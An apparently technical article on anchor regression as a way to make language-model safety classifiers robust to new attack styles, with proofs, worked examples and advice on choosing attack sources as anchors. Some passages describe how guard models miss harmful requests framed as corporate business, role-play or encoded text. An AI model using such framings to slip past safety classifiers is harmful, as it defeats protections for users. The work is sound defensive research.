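# Anchor regularisation for safety classifiers: attack sources as anchors, and the accuracy that invariance costs

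## Anchor regression and its guarantee under shifting data

Anchor regression is a statistical method for making predictions that hold up when the data change. It uses data collected under several recorded conditions, such as different hospitals, time periods or laboratory batches. It minimises the average error, as ordinary regression does, plus a penalty on errors that vary with the recorded condition, which is called the anchor. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and proved that, in a linear model, this penalised error equals the predictor's worst error over a specific set of changes in the data.

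Safety classifiers for language models face constantly changing data. Their training prompts usually come with a record of the attack source, which is the dataset, attack method or red-team tool (software that generates attacks for testing) that produced each prompt. If the attack source could serve as an anchor, a developer might train a classifier that depends less on patterns specific to known attacks, without first working out how intent, wording and source cause one another. No published study appears to have tried anchor regression on a safety classifier or on a reward model (a model that scores a chatbot's answers during training), so the case for it rests on the theorem, on measurements in other fields and on small models that can be solved by hand.

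### Safety classifiers and changing attacks

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or a response as harmful or benign. Developers use one to block dangerous requests before they reach a chatbot, or to check the chatbot's replies. Some are language models, known as guard models, and Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba have all released guard models publicly. Others are probes, which are simple classifiers, often linear, that take as input the internal activations of the language model they protect. Training adjusts the parameters of both kinds so that their outputs match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible on average.

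That procedure does not separate harmful content from the style of the harmful examples. Suppose that most harmful prompts in a training set are role-play jailbreaks, which ask the chatbot to play a character without rules, and that most benign prompts come from everyday conversations. Role-play wording then strongly predicts harm, and a classifier that relies on it will do well on new prompts from the same mixture. It will make errors when the styles change. It can miss a harmful request from an attacker who drops the role-play wording and poses as a company auditor, and it can flag a novelist's harmless request for help with a villain's dialogue because the wording resembles role-play.

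For example, *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a small language model trained to detect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to hijack a chatbot. The study then added 24 training examples that included malicious prompts in encoded or split-up form. Detection of such obfuscated attacks rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but correct decisions on benign prompts in the same forms fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training data held no benign prompts written that way, so the model learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack.

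Guard models can be much less accurate on unfamiliar attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. An IBM model had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it had done poorly on the public prompts too. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary professional business. Across all the models, 96.8% of answers were wrong on the 28 prompts with a corporate framing.

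The set of new prompts is small, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed. All but 10 of the 145 are harmful, whereas the public set contains hundreds of benign prompts, which most guard models classify more accurately. This difference cannot explain much of Qwen3Guard's fall, though, because the model caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts in the test as a whole. The cause of the fall is less certain than its size. Young suspects that some public prompts had leaked into the training data but cannot prove it, and lists a change in the data and overfitting to familiar prompt styles as other explanations. The cause matters here because a penalty on errors that vary between sources could reduce dependence on style but would not help if the model had memorised the test set. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) provides separate evidence of trouble,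 reporting large gaps for classifiers tested on datasets left out of their training.

A recorded attack source looks useful because it shows where a cue stops working. Suppose again that the classifier relies on role-play wording. Its scores may be about right on average in a collection of jailbreaks, but they will run too high in a collection of creative-writing requests. Ordinary training mixes the two collections and fits the overall average. Comparing the average error source by source reveals the reliance on role-play without anyone having to name the cue in advance. The comparison needs source labels only during training. A deployed classifier receives prompts without them, and no existing label would fit a new kind of attack.

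### The linear structural model

The guarantee of anchor regression concerns data that follow a linear structural equation model. In such a model each variable equals a weighted sum of the variables that influence it, plus noise. X is the vector of features that the classifier takes as input, for instance the activations that feed a probe. Y is the label to predict. H stands for hidden confounders, which are unobserved causes of both the features and the label. The anchor A is an observed variable that may influence X, Y and H while none of them influences it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues stack X, Y and H into one long vector and write

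(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA.

The matrix B holds the influences of X, Y and H on one another, so that the entry in the row for Y and the column for some feature is the direct effect of that feature on the label. The vector ε is random noise with mean zero, independent of the anchor. The matrix M, called the shift matrix, gives the strength with which each component of the anchor pushes each variable. Solving the equation for the stacked vector gives

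(X, Y, H) = (Id − B)⁻¹(ε + MA),

where Id is the identity matrix. Every data point is thus some noise plus a push from the anchor, and both pass through the same system of influences.

Anchor regression can be used without knowing B or M. The features may cause the label, the label may cause the features, and there may be feedback loops, provided that Id − B has an inverse. With a single feature, a single confounder and a single anchor, Rothenhäusler and colleagues count 512 possible arrow diagrams. This freedom is useful for text, where it is hard to tell whether a phrase makes a request harmful or whether a harmful purpose made the writer choose the phrase. The model still requires that the influences be linear and that no arrow point into the anchor.

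When the anchor is a category, such as an attack source, it enters the equation as one dummy variable per source, equal to 1 for prompts from that source and 0 for all others. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) presents dummy-coded groups as a common use of the method. MA is then a fixed vector for each source, and in the original model, sources differ only in where their data are centred. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) relaxed this by showing that the noise need only be uncorrelated with the anchor, so some sources may be noisier than others.

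A harmful-or-benign label fits the linear model imperfectly. If Y can only be 0 or 1, a source cannot increase it by an arbitrary amount, and its relation to the features can only be approximately linear. The theorem is exact for a numerical target and squared error, so applying the same reasoning to a classifier does not carry over the exact guarantee.

### The anchor loss and its special cases

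A linear predictor with coefficients b outputs the weighted sum Xᵀb. Its residual is the label minus the prediction, Y − Xᵀb. Let P_A denote the projection onto the anchor, meaning the part of a quantity that a linear function of A can predict. With dummy-coded sources, the projection of the residual is simply the mean residual of the source that the prompt came from. Anchor regression picks the b that minimises

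E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²],

where E is the average over the training distribution and γ, the penalty strength, is a number that the user sets. For separate sources, Londschien writes the same loss in a form that is easier to read:

Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ Σₑ wₑ μₑ(b)².

Here wₑ is the share of the training data from source e, σₑ²(b) is the variance of the residuals within that source, and μₑ(b) is their mean.

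If harmful prompts are coded as 1 and benign prompts as 0, a source in which 70% of prompts are harmful and the predictions average 0.9 has a mean residual of −0.2. It adds 0.04 to the loss, multiplied by γ and by the source's share of the data. Another source may produce just as many mistakes, but if they are split evenly between scores that are too high and scores that are too low, its mean residual is zero and it adds nothing to the part of the loss that γ multiplies.

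The anchor penalty acts only on each source's mean residual, whereas methods such as GroupDRO, which minimises the error of the worst group, target each group's total error. The total squared error of a source is its residual variance plus its squared mean residual. A source full of ambiguous prompts or careless labels has a high variance whatever the classifier does, so a method that minimises the largest total error will concentrate on that source. Londschien argues that such reweighting makes the estimates noisier without making them more robust.

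Three values of γ give familiar methods:

- At γ = 0 the source means drop out of the loss altogether. Statisticians call this partialling out. One subtracts each source's averages from its features and labels and then fits what is left.
- At γ = 1 the two parts of the loss add up to the plain mean squared error, and the result is ordinary least squares.
- As γ grows towards infinity, the solution approaches the instrumental-variables estimate that economists compute by two-stage least squares. If some predictors have a mean residual of zero in every source, the limit is the one among them with the smallest training error.

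Bühlmann and Ćevid point out that using the anchor as an additional input to the regression corresponds to γ = 0. Giving a classifier the attack source as an extra feature during training is therefore the opposite of guarding against differences between sources. The classifier can use the source label to explain those differences, but the label is missing at deployment.

For a linear model, one can minimise the loss by running ordinary least squares on transformed data. The transformation splits the centred features and labels into the part that the anchor predicts and the rest, multiplies the predicted part by √γ, and adds the two back together. With γ = 4, each source's average is then twice as far from the overall average as in the real data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the result artificially perturbed data. Roughly, the method protects against sources like those in the training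 set but more extreme.

### The worst-case guarantee

To state the guarantee, replace the push from the training anchors, MA, by some new vector v:

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + v.

The influences in B and the distribution of the noise stay as they were. The vector v is a shift, and E_v denotes the average over the shifted data. Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues holds for every choice of coefficients b:

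E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²] = sup E_v[(Y − Xᵀb)²].

The left side is the anchor loss on the training data. The right side is the largest mean squared error over all shifts v in the set

C_γ = {v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ}.

The sign ⪯ compares matrices. Here it means that a shift belongs to the set, and is called covered, if along every direction in the space of X, Y and H it is at most √γ times the typical size (the root mean square) of the anchors' effect along that direction in the training data. Bühlmann and Ćevid write that γ = 5 corresponds to perturbations √5 times as large as those observed.

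The proof is short. Since the model is linear, the residual of any fixed predictor on shifted data is a weighted sum of noise and shift, wᵀ(ε + v), with weights w that depend on b and B. The noise has mean zero and is unrelated to the shift, so squaring and averaging leaves no cross term:

E_v[(Y − Xᵀb)²] = E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀv)².

Only (wᵀv)² depends on the shift. By the definition of the set C_γ, its largest value over that set is γ E[(wᵀMA)²], which is γ times the average squared effect of the training anchors on the same residual.

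In the training data, the residual is wᵀ(ε + MA). The anchor predicts wᵀMA but not wᵀε, so the within-source part of the anchor loss is E[(wᵀε)²] and the γ-weighted part is γ E[(wᵀMA)²]. Their sum is the worst-case error. The user never needs to know w, B or M separately. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) attributes this to the problem's setup, which limits future shifts to a multiple of the shifts in the training data. The training data are therefore enough to compute both the worst-case loss and the predictor that minimises it.

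Because the equation holds for every b, it also gives the worst-case error of a linear predictor trained by another method. Ordinary least squares, the case γ = 1, already gives some protection, because it minimises the worst-case error over shifts as strong as the typical training shift. Anchor regression extends that protection to larger shifts.

The theorem describes the full training distribution. With a finite sample, the source means must be estimated, and the estimate is poor for a source with few prompts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also prove a finite-sample bound, in which the size of the smallest source limits the precision.

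### A worked example

Example 2 in the paper by Rothenhäusler and colleagues has one feature and one hidden confounder. The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H, ε_X and ε_Y are independent standard normal variables. The training data follow

X = A + H + ε_X,

Y = X + 2H + ε_Y.

The feature has a true effect of 1 on the target. The confounder raises both X and Y, so X looks more predictive than its own effect warrants. The residual of a predictor with coefficient b is

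Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)ε_X + ε_Y.

Its anchor part is (1 − b)A, with mean square (1 − b)². The rest has variance (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1. The anchor loss is therefore

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best coefficient, b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). Partialling out yields 2, least squares yields 5/3, and the instrumental-variables limit yields 1, the true effect.

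If a new environment fixes the anchor's push at a constant t instead of ±1, the mean squared error becomes (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + t²(1 − b)². The formula gives the following errors for several penalty strengths and shifts.

| Penalty strength | b | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = √5 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (partialling out) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 19.00 |
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
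| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| γ → ∞ (instrumental variables) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The column for t = 1 also gives the error on the training distribution, because A² always equals 1. Least squares has the lowest error there because it minimises training error. The largest shift that γ = 5 covers is √5, where anchor regression has an error of 4.43, compared with 5.44 for least squares and 5 for instrumental variables. The anchor loss at γ = 5 is also 4.43, as expected from the theorem.

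Least squares uses X partly as a stand-in for the confounder H, which works as long as the two move together in the usual proportion. When X shifts and H does not, the excess coefficient of 0.67 passes two thirds of the shift into the residual. Instrumental variables removes the excess, which makes the error constant under any shift in X. But it also discards everything X reveals about H, so the error never drops below 5. With γ = 5, the predictor keeps some of that information, but its error on ordinary data is 4.10, against 3.67 for least squares.

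For a shift of known size t, the best penalty strength in this example is γ = t². The paper evaluates a shift of 1.8, where the best value would be 3.24, and finds that none of the three classical methods gives the lowest error. Once t² exceeds 2 + 2γ, instrumental variables does better than anchor regression. For γ = 5, this happens at shifts beyond about 3.5.

### Which shifts the guarantee covers

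The guarantee covers shifts that act on the features, the label and the hidden confounders, whereas many robustness results allow changes in the features only. However, the direction of a shift must lie in the span of M, meaning that the shift must be a combination of effects that the anchors had in the training data.

An example from the appendix of Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows how narrow the set of covered shifts can be. A single anchor pushes one feature, X₁, by one unit and the hidden confounder H by two units. The covered shifts are exactly those that move H twice as far as X₁. A shift in X₁ alone is not covered, however small the shift or large γ. If a second anchor pushes X₁ by itself, the covered set becomes an ellipse, which expands as γ grows to include every combination of shifts in the two variables. With attack sources as anchors, the number of independent directions around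 the overall mean is at most one less than the number of sources, while a probe may have thousands of input features. The theorem therefore does not protect against arbitrary bounded changes in X, Y or H, and the anchor loss does not limit the error in a direction in which no training source shifts the data.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that anchors for shifts that never occur in practice make predictions needlessly conservative, although they see the appeal of recording as many anchors as possible.

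The guarantee also covers shifts only up to a certain size. The set C_γ bases this limit on an average over the training data, so rare sources have little effect on it. Londschien gives an example in which 90% of the data have shifts of size 1 along one axis and 10% have shifts of size 3 along another. The average squared shift is 0.9 along both axes. The rare shifts have a squared size of 9, so covering them requires a γ of at least 10, which also expands the covered set tenfold in squared size along the common axis. The size of the rare shift cancels out of this calculation, so the required γ depends only on the shift's share of the data. A source that supplies 1% of the prompts and moves the data in a direction of its own needs a γ of about 100. Giving every source equal weight in the loss, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise for unbalanced data, reduces the problem. Londschien proposes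 replacing the average over sources in the penalty with an average over the worst ones.

The bound on worst-case error assumes the average noise of the training data. A source with unusually noisy labels can therefore have an error above the bound, even if its shift lies inside the set of covered shifts.

Several other kinds of change fall outside the theorem:

- The influences in B may change, for example when a phrase that used to signal harm comes into innocent use.
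- The spread of the data may change while its centre stays put. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, note that a later method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients, extends anchor regression to shifts of this kind.
- The shift may depend on the noise. An attacker who tries many prompts and keeps the ones that the classifier misses is selecting on ε, and the cross term that vanished in the proof comes back.

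The guarantee does not require causal knowledge and generally does not provide it. An instrumental variable in the strict sense may affect the label only through the features, whereas an anchor may also affect the label or the confounders directly. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) describes how, under this weaker assumption, the user can no longer make causal claims but keeps the robustness.

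Example 2 shows this trade-off if the anchor acts on the confounder instead of the feature, so that H = A + ε_H and X = H + ε_X, with Y = X + 2H + ε_Y as before. The same calculation gives b = (4 + 3γ)/(2 + γ). As γ grows, the coefficient rises from 2 towards 3, away from the true effect of 1. This is the right direction for prediction. If a new environment sets the push on H to a constant t, the causal coefficient has an error of 5 + 4t², which grows without limit, while the coefficient 3 has an error of 5 at every t. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar comparison for shifts in a hidden confounder, in which the direct causal effect did worse at every shift size than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5. Bühlmann and Ćevid call the method's limit for large γ a "diluted causal" parameter. Its residuals have the same distribution under all covered shifts,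 but it equals the causal effect only under the stricter assumptions of instrumental variables.

Of the theorem's assumptions, linearity fits modern classifiers least well. Rothenhäusler and colleagues define a nonlinear version of the loss and conjecture that it behaves much like the linear one, but they have no equally simple description of the shifts it covers. Londschien has since fitted a related penalty to boosted trees and a neural network using taxi fare data, and also notes that the guarantee would need a separate analysis for these models. Among safety classifiers, a linear probe on fixed activations is closest to the theorem's setting, while a guard model whose internal layers all change during training is far from it.

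## When an attack-source variable qualifies as an anchor

The worst-case guarantee requires an anchor that stands outside the system it moves. An attack source qualifies under three conditions:

- Exogeneity: the features, the label and their hidden causes do not influence the source, and nothing else influences both the source and these variables.
- Strength: the source moves the features by more than chance would.
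- Direction: the differences between training sources resemble the changes that the classifier will meet later.

Exogeneity has two parts. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016), a framework for learning causal relations from several datasets, divides variables into a system and the context in which someone observed it. Under its exogeneity assumption, no system variable causes a context variable. A further assumption, which *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) restates, is that the two have no hidden common cause. Attack sources can violate this second assumption even when nobody looks at the prompts. If a red team's biology project has its own attack tool and its own list of requests, the project determines both the tool and the content. The project would then be a better anchor than the tool.

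A simulation in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) illustrates why an anchor needs a strong effect. The anchor takes the values −1, 0 and 1 and shifts one feature, an effect of the target, by 0.3 times the anchor's value. Over 100 repetitions, anchor regression stayed much further from the causal coefficients than the paper's own estimators did, although every method used the setting that performed best on the test data. The paper attributes this to the weak shift. The mean square of the shift is only 0.06, so covering a one-unit shift in that feature takes a γ of about 17.

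The choice of anchor depends on what the developer wants to guard against. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise choosing location as the anchor for robustness across locations, and the experimental batch for robustness across batches. A developer who expects new jailbreak styles therefore needs a variable that records differences in style.

### Why the data cannot settle exogeneity

The method does not need the full causal graph. It needs only an anchor with no incoming arrows, but the fit does not show whether an anchor meets that condition. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021) point out in *Distributional Anchor Regression* that the fitting procedure does not depend on the structural model. It will produce coefficients for any grouping of the prompts, including one that violates exogeneity.

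A small model shows why the data cannot reveal the violation. Let Y be a score for the severity of a request, X a feature of its text, and A a source coded as +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose that

Y = A + ε_Y,

X = Y + ε_X,

with independent standard normal noise. Here the source influences severity, as it would if each attack tool came with its own list of requests. Now reverse the story. People arrive with requests whose severity has the same overall distribution as before, and they choose source +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2Y)). The text still equals severity plus noise. By Bayes' rule, the two stories produce exactly the same joint distribution of A, X and Y, so no amount of data can tell them apart.

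The anchor loss is also the same in both:

(1 − b)²(1 + γ) + b²,

with its minimum at b = (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). Least squares gives b = 0.67 and a training error of 0.67. With γ = 5, b is 0.86 and the training error is 0.78.

If the source influences severity, the extra error can be worth accepting. When a new source raises severity by 4, least squares has an error of 2.33 and anchor regression has an error of 1.08. If severity determines the source, a change in which tools people use alters neither the requests nor their text. The errors then stay at 0.67 for least squares and 0.78 for anchor regression, so the penalty brings no gain. The penalty would still help if people began to make more severe requests, but that is a different shift from the arrival of a new tool.

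A weaker guarantee holds without exogeneity. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if the features, the label and a single anchor are jointly normal, the anchor loss equals a quantile of the mean squared error across values of the anchor. At γ = 3.84, that quantile is the 95th percentile. They give a similar result for discrete anchors. The guarantee needs no causal model, but it covers only anchor values drawn from the training distribution, not stronger shifts.

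### Candidate anchors

No study appears to have examined whether the sources in safety datasets are exogenous, so the case for each candidate anchor has to rest on reasoning about how people produce the data. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, the closest precedent, considers the dataset, year of admission, ward, type of insurance and diagnosis codes as anchors. Most of these may be exogenous because hospitals record them at the start of a stay. But hospitals typically assign diagnosis codes at the end, when the patient's condition has already influenced the codes. For prompts, the corresponding question is whether the source was fixed before the prompt existed.

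A red-team tool is a good candidate for an anchor when the developer runs several tools on the same list of requests, because the tool then shapes the wording and the request does not influence the choice of tool. A tool that comes with its own requests can also be exogenous, because an anchor may influence the label as well as the text. The tool is not exogenous if the red team matches tools to requests, for example by using an encoding tool for malware and a role-play tool for fraud. Many tools also produce only harmful prompts, and these single-class sources cause a separate problem in the training data.

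A dataset name combines several influences that precede the prompts, such as the instructions to writers, the period, and the labelling rules. But curators often choose prompts after reading them. If a curator searches chat logs for ingenious jailbreaks and collects them in one dataset, the wording of the prompts determines the dataset name. The hospital data have a similar flaw, because age and illness partly determine which database holds a patient's record. Most of the nine databases exclude children, and one contains only patients with a suspected infection. The intensive-care study still treats the dataset as a plausible anchor, since its aim is to predict well on new datasets.

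The date on which someone wrote a prompt is close to exogenous, because the prompt's content cannot affect the date. The date on which a moderator reported it is less suitable, because moderators may report alarming prompts sooner. Splitting the data into periods before and after a filter update has a related problem if the developer updated the filter in response to attacks. Even an exogenous date protects only against changes that resemble earlier trends, and a new attack technique may not resemble them.

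When people write in their mother tongue, the language is settled before the request, but an attacker who translates a request into a rare language to evade a filter chooses the language afterwards. A developer can avoid this problem by translating a fixed list of requests into every language. A deployed classifier can also detect a prompt's language, so language could serve as an input instead of an anchor. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) found in *When Shift Happens* that adding inputs with information about a hidden confounder can improve predictions in new environments. Using language as an input is less useful for languages missing from the training data.

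An annotation batch is exogenous if the labelling team fills batches at random, but not if it sends difficult prompts to senior annotators. Even when batches are random, the penalty may leave the fit unchanged. Strict and lenient annotators label similar prompts differently, so the batches may differ in their average label but not in their average features. No linear predictor can then change the differences between the batches' mean residuals, so the penalty adds the same amount to the loss for every b.

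### Style tags inferred from the text

Many prompts have no recorded source, so a developer might ask a language model to read each one and assign a style tag such as "role-play" or "encoded". The text then causes the tag, so the tag cannot be exogenous.

Such a tag, which depends only on the prompt X, can also make the penalty ineffective. Suppose a flexible classifier has learned E[Y | X], the average label for each input. Its predictions are right on average for every X, so they are also right on average among all prompts with a given tag. The mean residual is therefore zero for every tag, even if the classifier relies heavily on role-play wording. A recorded source can expose this reliance because it contains information that X lacks. A penalty based on tags can change the fit of a linear probe, which may be unable to represent E[Y | X], but only by correcting errors that come from the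 probe's limited form.

Invariant learning, which seeks cues that predict the label equally well in every environment, faces a related problem when environment labels are missing. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives an example with two environments and two cues. One cue disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the other disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. Environment labels make the unstable cue easy to identify. If the environments are mixed equally without labels, both cues disagree with the label 20% of the time, and a learner cannot tell which is stable. Two existing methods for inferring environments failed in such cases and did worse than ordinary training.

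*ZIN* (2022) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning invariant cues with auxiliary variables in place of environment labels. The graph-learning paper objects that such variables are often unavailable and that their requirements cannot be verified without more assumptions.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) reports more encouraging results. Its method starts with a reference model and looks for the grouping under which that model's predictions are least stable. If the reference model relies only on the unstable cue, the resulting groups can be more informative than the recorded ones, as they were on a benchmark of coloured digits. With an ordinary reference model, which mixes stable and unstable cues, the method worked on a set of bird photographs but has no guarantee. Because the method uses the labels to form the groups, these groups are not exogenous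 either. They may be useful for other methods, but they do not restore anchor regression's guarantee.

### Live traffic and filters on success

In live traffic, users choose their own attack methods. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon usually has more reason to look up a jailbreak than someone who wants a recipe, so harmful intent influences the source as well as the wording and the label. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* describes a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor diagnoses a patient before choosing a treatment, so the treatment may not be exogenous to the measurements behind the diagnosis. A penalty based on live sources partly reflects differences between the people who choose each method. It may still improve predictions, as the endogenous diagnosis codes did in the intensive-care study, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

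Attack tools that keep only successful prompts create a dependence between the attack source and the requests, even when the developer chose the tools without looking at the requests. Suppose two tools each rewrite the same 1,000 harmful requests, half of them mild and half severe. The first tool disguises requests well, and 80% of its prompts succeed against the target model whatever their severity. The second succeeds with 60% of mild requests and 10% of severe ones. If each tool saves only its successes, the first contributes 400 mild and 400 severe prompts, and the second contributes 300 mild and 50 severe ones. Severe requests now make up 50% of the first tool's prompts and 14% of the second's, although both tools started with the same requests.

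Success is a collider, which means a common effect of two variables. Reddy and colleagues explain that two independent causes of a collider become dependent when one conditions on it. Saving only the successful attempts conditions on success. The dependence is more direct if the developer labels a prompt harmful only when the target model gave a harmful answer, because the filter then selects on the label itself. Keeping the failed attempts and recording which tool made each one removes this problem. Users of a public dataset that contains only successes cannot make up for the missing prompts by reweighting unless they know how the chance of success depended on the request.

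### Random assignment by the defender

A defender can make a source exogenous by assigning it at random. The defender first collects harmful and benign requests in plain language, then randomly draws an attack style for each request, with the same probabilities for both kinds. A person or a language model rewrites the request in that style. The draw does not depend on the request or on anything that influenced it, so the assigned style meets both parts of the exogeneity condition.

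The defender has to keep each prompt in its randomly assigned style, even if the rewriting went badly. If a language model refuses to put some severe requests into a persuasive style and the defender discards them, the remaining severe requests are unevenly distributed across styles. To avoid this, a person can write the refused cases by hand, or the defender can drop those requests from every style. Annotators reintroduce the same selection if they later move prompts to the style they most resemble.

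Rewriting can change a request's meaning. For example, a question about poisons may become harmless inside a pharmacology exam. This does not violate exogeneity, because an anchor may influence the label, but someone must label the finished prompt instead of copying the original's label. Random assignment also does not guarantee that the anchor moves the data in the same direction as future attacks. The directions will differ somewhat if the defender's imitations of role-play prompts differ from real attackers' role-play prompts.

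### Noisy source labels

Records of attack sources contain mistakes. Maintainers of public collections copy prompts from one another and may attribute a prompt to the wrong tool. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, studied this situation for linear models in which the true anchor is observed only through noisy measurements, called proxies.

One proxy still gives a guarantee, but for smaller shifts. With a single anchor and the true values recorded, the limit on the mean square of a covered shift is γ times the anchor's own mean square. With a proxy, the multiple falls to

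1 + (γ − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the reliability ratio, is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true anchor. With γ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the guarantee covers only what γ = 3 would cover with perfect records. For γ above 1, this is still more than least squares covers. The difficulty is that the data on features, labels and a single proxy do not generally determine ρ. In simulations, Oberst and colleagues corrected for the noise by assuming a ratio of 0.4, which gave a wrong estimate of the worst-case error whenever the true ratio differed. By the formula above, the estimate is too low if the true ratio is below 0.4, because the correction is then too weak, and too high if the true ratio is above 0.4. With several anchors, a larger γ cannot generally compensate for the noise, because the noise may shrink the covered set more in some directions than in others.

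Mislabelled sources have a similar effect. Suppose two sources are equally common, a fraction p of the prompts from each is labelled as the other, and these errors do not depend on the prompt. The same calculation gives ρ = (1 − 2p)². If 10% of the labels are wrong, ρ is 0.64 and a γ of 5 has the effect of a γ of 3.56. If 20% are wrong, ρ falls to 0.36.

Two proxies with independent errors restore the full guarantee. To see why, let a residual R contain the term cA, where A has variance 1, and let the two records be W = A + e₁ and Z = A + e₂. The penalty should equal c². Using W alone gives

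Cov(R, W)² / Var(W) = c² / (1 + Var(e₁)),

which is too small because the recording error inflates the variance of W. Oberst and colleagues use both records instead:

Cov(R, W) Cov(R, Z) / Cov(W, Z) = c².

The proxies' errors drop out because they are independent of each other, of the anchor and of the noise in the data. With more than one anchor, each proxy must also vary with the anchors in every direction in which they vary. In simulations, the two-proxy estimator matched anchor regression on the true anchor, while the one-proxy estimator approached least squares as the proxy's error grew.

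Uneven noise can also change which features the model relies on. In another simulation, one anchor influenced causes of the target and a second influenced its effects. Both proxies measured the second anchor less precisely. The one-proxy estimator gave more weight to the effects because the noise made their shifts harder to detect. By analogy, an inaccurately recorded attack source could make the cues of that attack look more stable than they are.

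The gains were small in the paper's test on real data, where the task was to predict air pollution in five Chinese cities during a season left out of training. Temperature served as a proxy for seasonal change. Cross-validation selected no penalty in 11 of 20 cases. In the other nine, average squared error fell from 0.537 with least squares to 0.531. Using two copies of temperature with slight artificial noise gave the same average as using one.

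The attack tool's log and the dataset maintainer's record might serve as two proxies for the attack source, if neither was copied from the other. Two language models that guess the source from the prompt would not work, because they are likely to make the same mistakes, and those mistakes depend on the text.

### Robust prediction without causal coefficients

In November 2026, Berarducci and colleagues compared anchor regression with their own method, causal regularisation, which uses differences in the averages of squares and products of the variables. They simulated two environments in which a feature X₁ causes the target Y, and Y causes a second feature X₂. The causal coefficients for predicting Y are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. One environment shifts X₁ by an average of 3, and the other shifts X₂ by an average of 1. They used the environment as the anchor.

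As the penalties increased, causal regularisation moved towards the causal coefficients, but anchor regression did not. An indicator for two environments only requires the mean residual to be the same in both. The causal pair (1, 0) meets this requirement, but so do the other pairs on a line through it. Anchor regression selects the pair on that line with the smallest training error, and that pair gives X₂ some weight because X₂ helps predict Y.

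The prediction guarantee still holds, because the theorem bounds the error of every linear predictor and does not require unique or causal coefficients. Because the mean residuals are equal in the two environments, the error stays constant for shifts along the line between the environments' averages, and the weight on X₂ reduces that error. The guarantee does not cover a shift in X₂ alone. Covering it would require a third source that moves the features in another direction.

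Causal regularisation does not always find the causal coefficients either. In another example by Berarducci and colleagues, with a hidden confounder and a shift that acts directly on the target, its coefficients approached 0.44 and −0.92, while the causal values were again 1 and 0. It also did not always predict better than least squares. On gene-expression data with 417 unseen experimental conditions, least squares had the lower error in about 75% of conditions when the training set was large. With only 100 cells from each training environment, causal regularisation had the lower error in about 77%. If the developer wants an attack source only for prediction, distance from the causal coefficients is therefore a poor reason to reject it.

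### Choosing and checking an anchor

A developer can decide whether to use a source variable as follows:

1. Find out who or what fixed its value, and when. If the content of the prompt or the user's intent played a part, look for an earlier variable, such as the project that commissioned the prompts, or assign styles at random.
2. Ask which prompts the collectors discarded. If they filtered on success, obtain the failed attempts or do not rely on the guarantee for that source.
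3. Name the future change that the anchor should represent, and check that the training sources differ in that respect.
4. Trace a sample of prompts to their origin to estimate how many source names are wrong. Look for a second, independent record if the share is high.
5. If the history remains unknown, treat the penalty as a heuristic and judge it by a held-out-source test.

Several checks on the data can then expose a bad anchor. If styles were assigned to requests at random, the topic, severity and length of the original requests should differ between styles only by chance. A clear imbalance suggests that the random draw was faulty or that the data was filtered afterwards. This check doesn't apply to tools that come with their own requests, because those tools legitimately influence topic and severity.

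To test for strength, the developer can measure how much the average features differ between sources, then compare those differences with the ones that remain after shuffling the source names many times. If the real differences are no larger than the shuffled ones, the penalty will mostly respond to sampling noise.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe two further tests. The first, which they call projectability, is whether any linear predictor can have a mean residual of zero in every source. A failure indicates that labels differ between sources in a way the features cannot explain, as when some sources have stricter annotators than others. A probe with thousands of features and a dozen sources will almost always pass, so the test is more informative for small models.

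The second test compares the coefficients at γ = 0 with those in the limit of large γ. If they agree, the predictor is the same at every penalty strength γ. Under additional assumptions, including that the anchors shift every feature directly, agreement also implies that the coefficients are causal. A valid anchor can produce disagreement, so disagreement does not show that an anchor is invalid.

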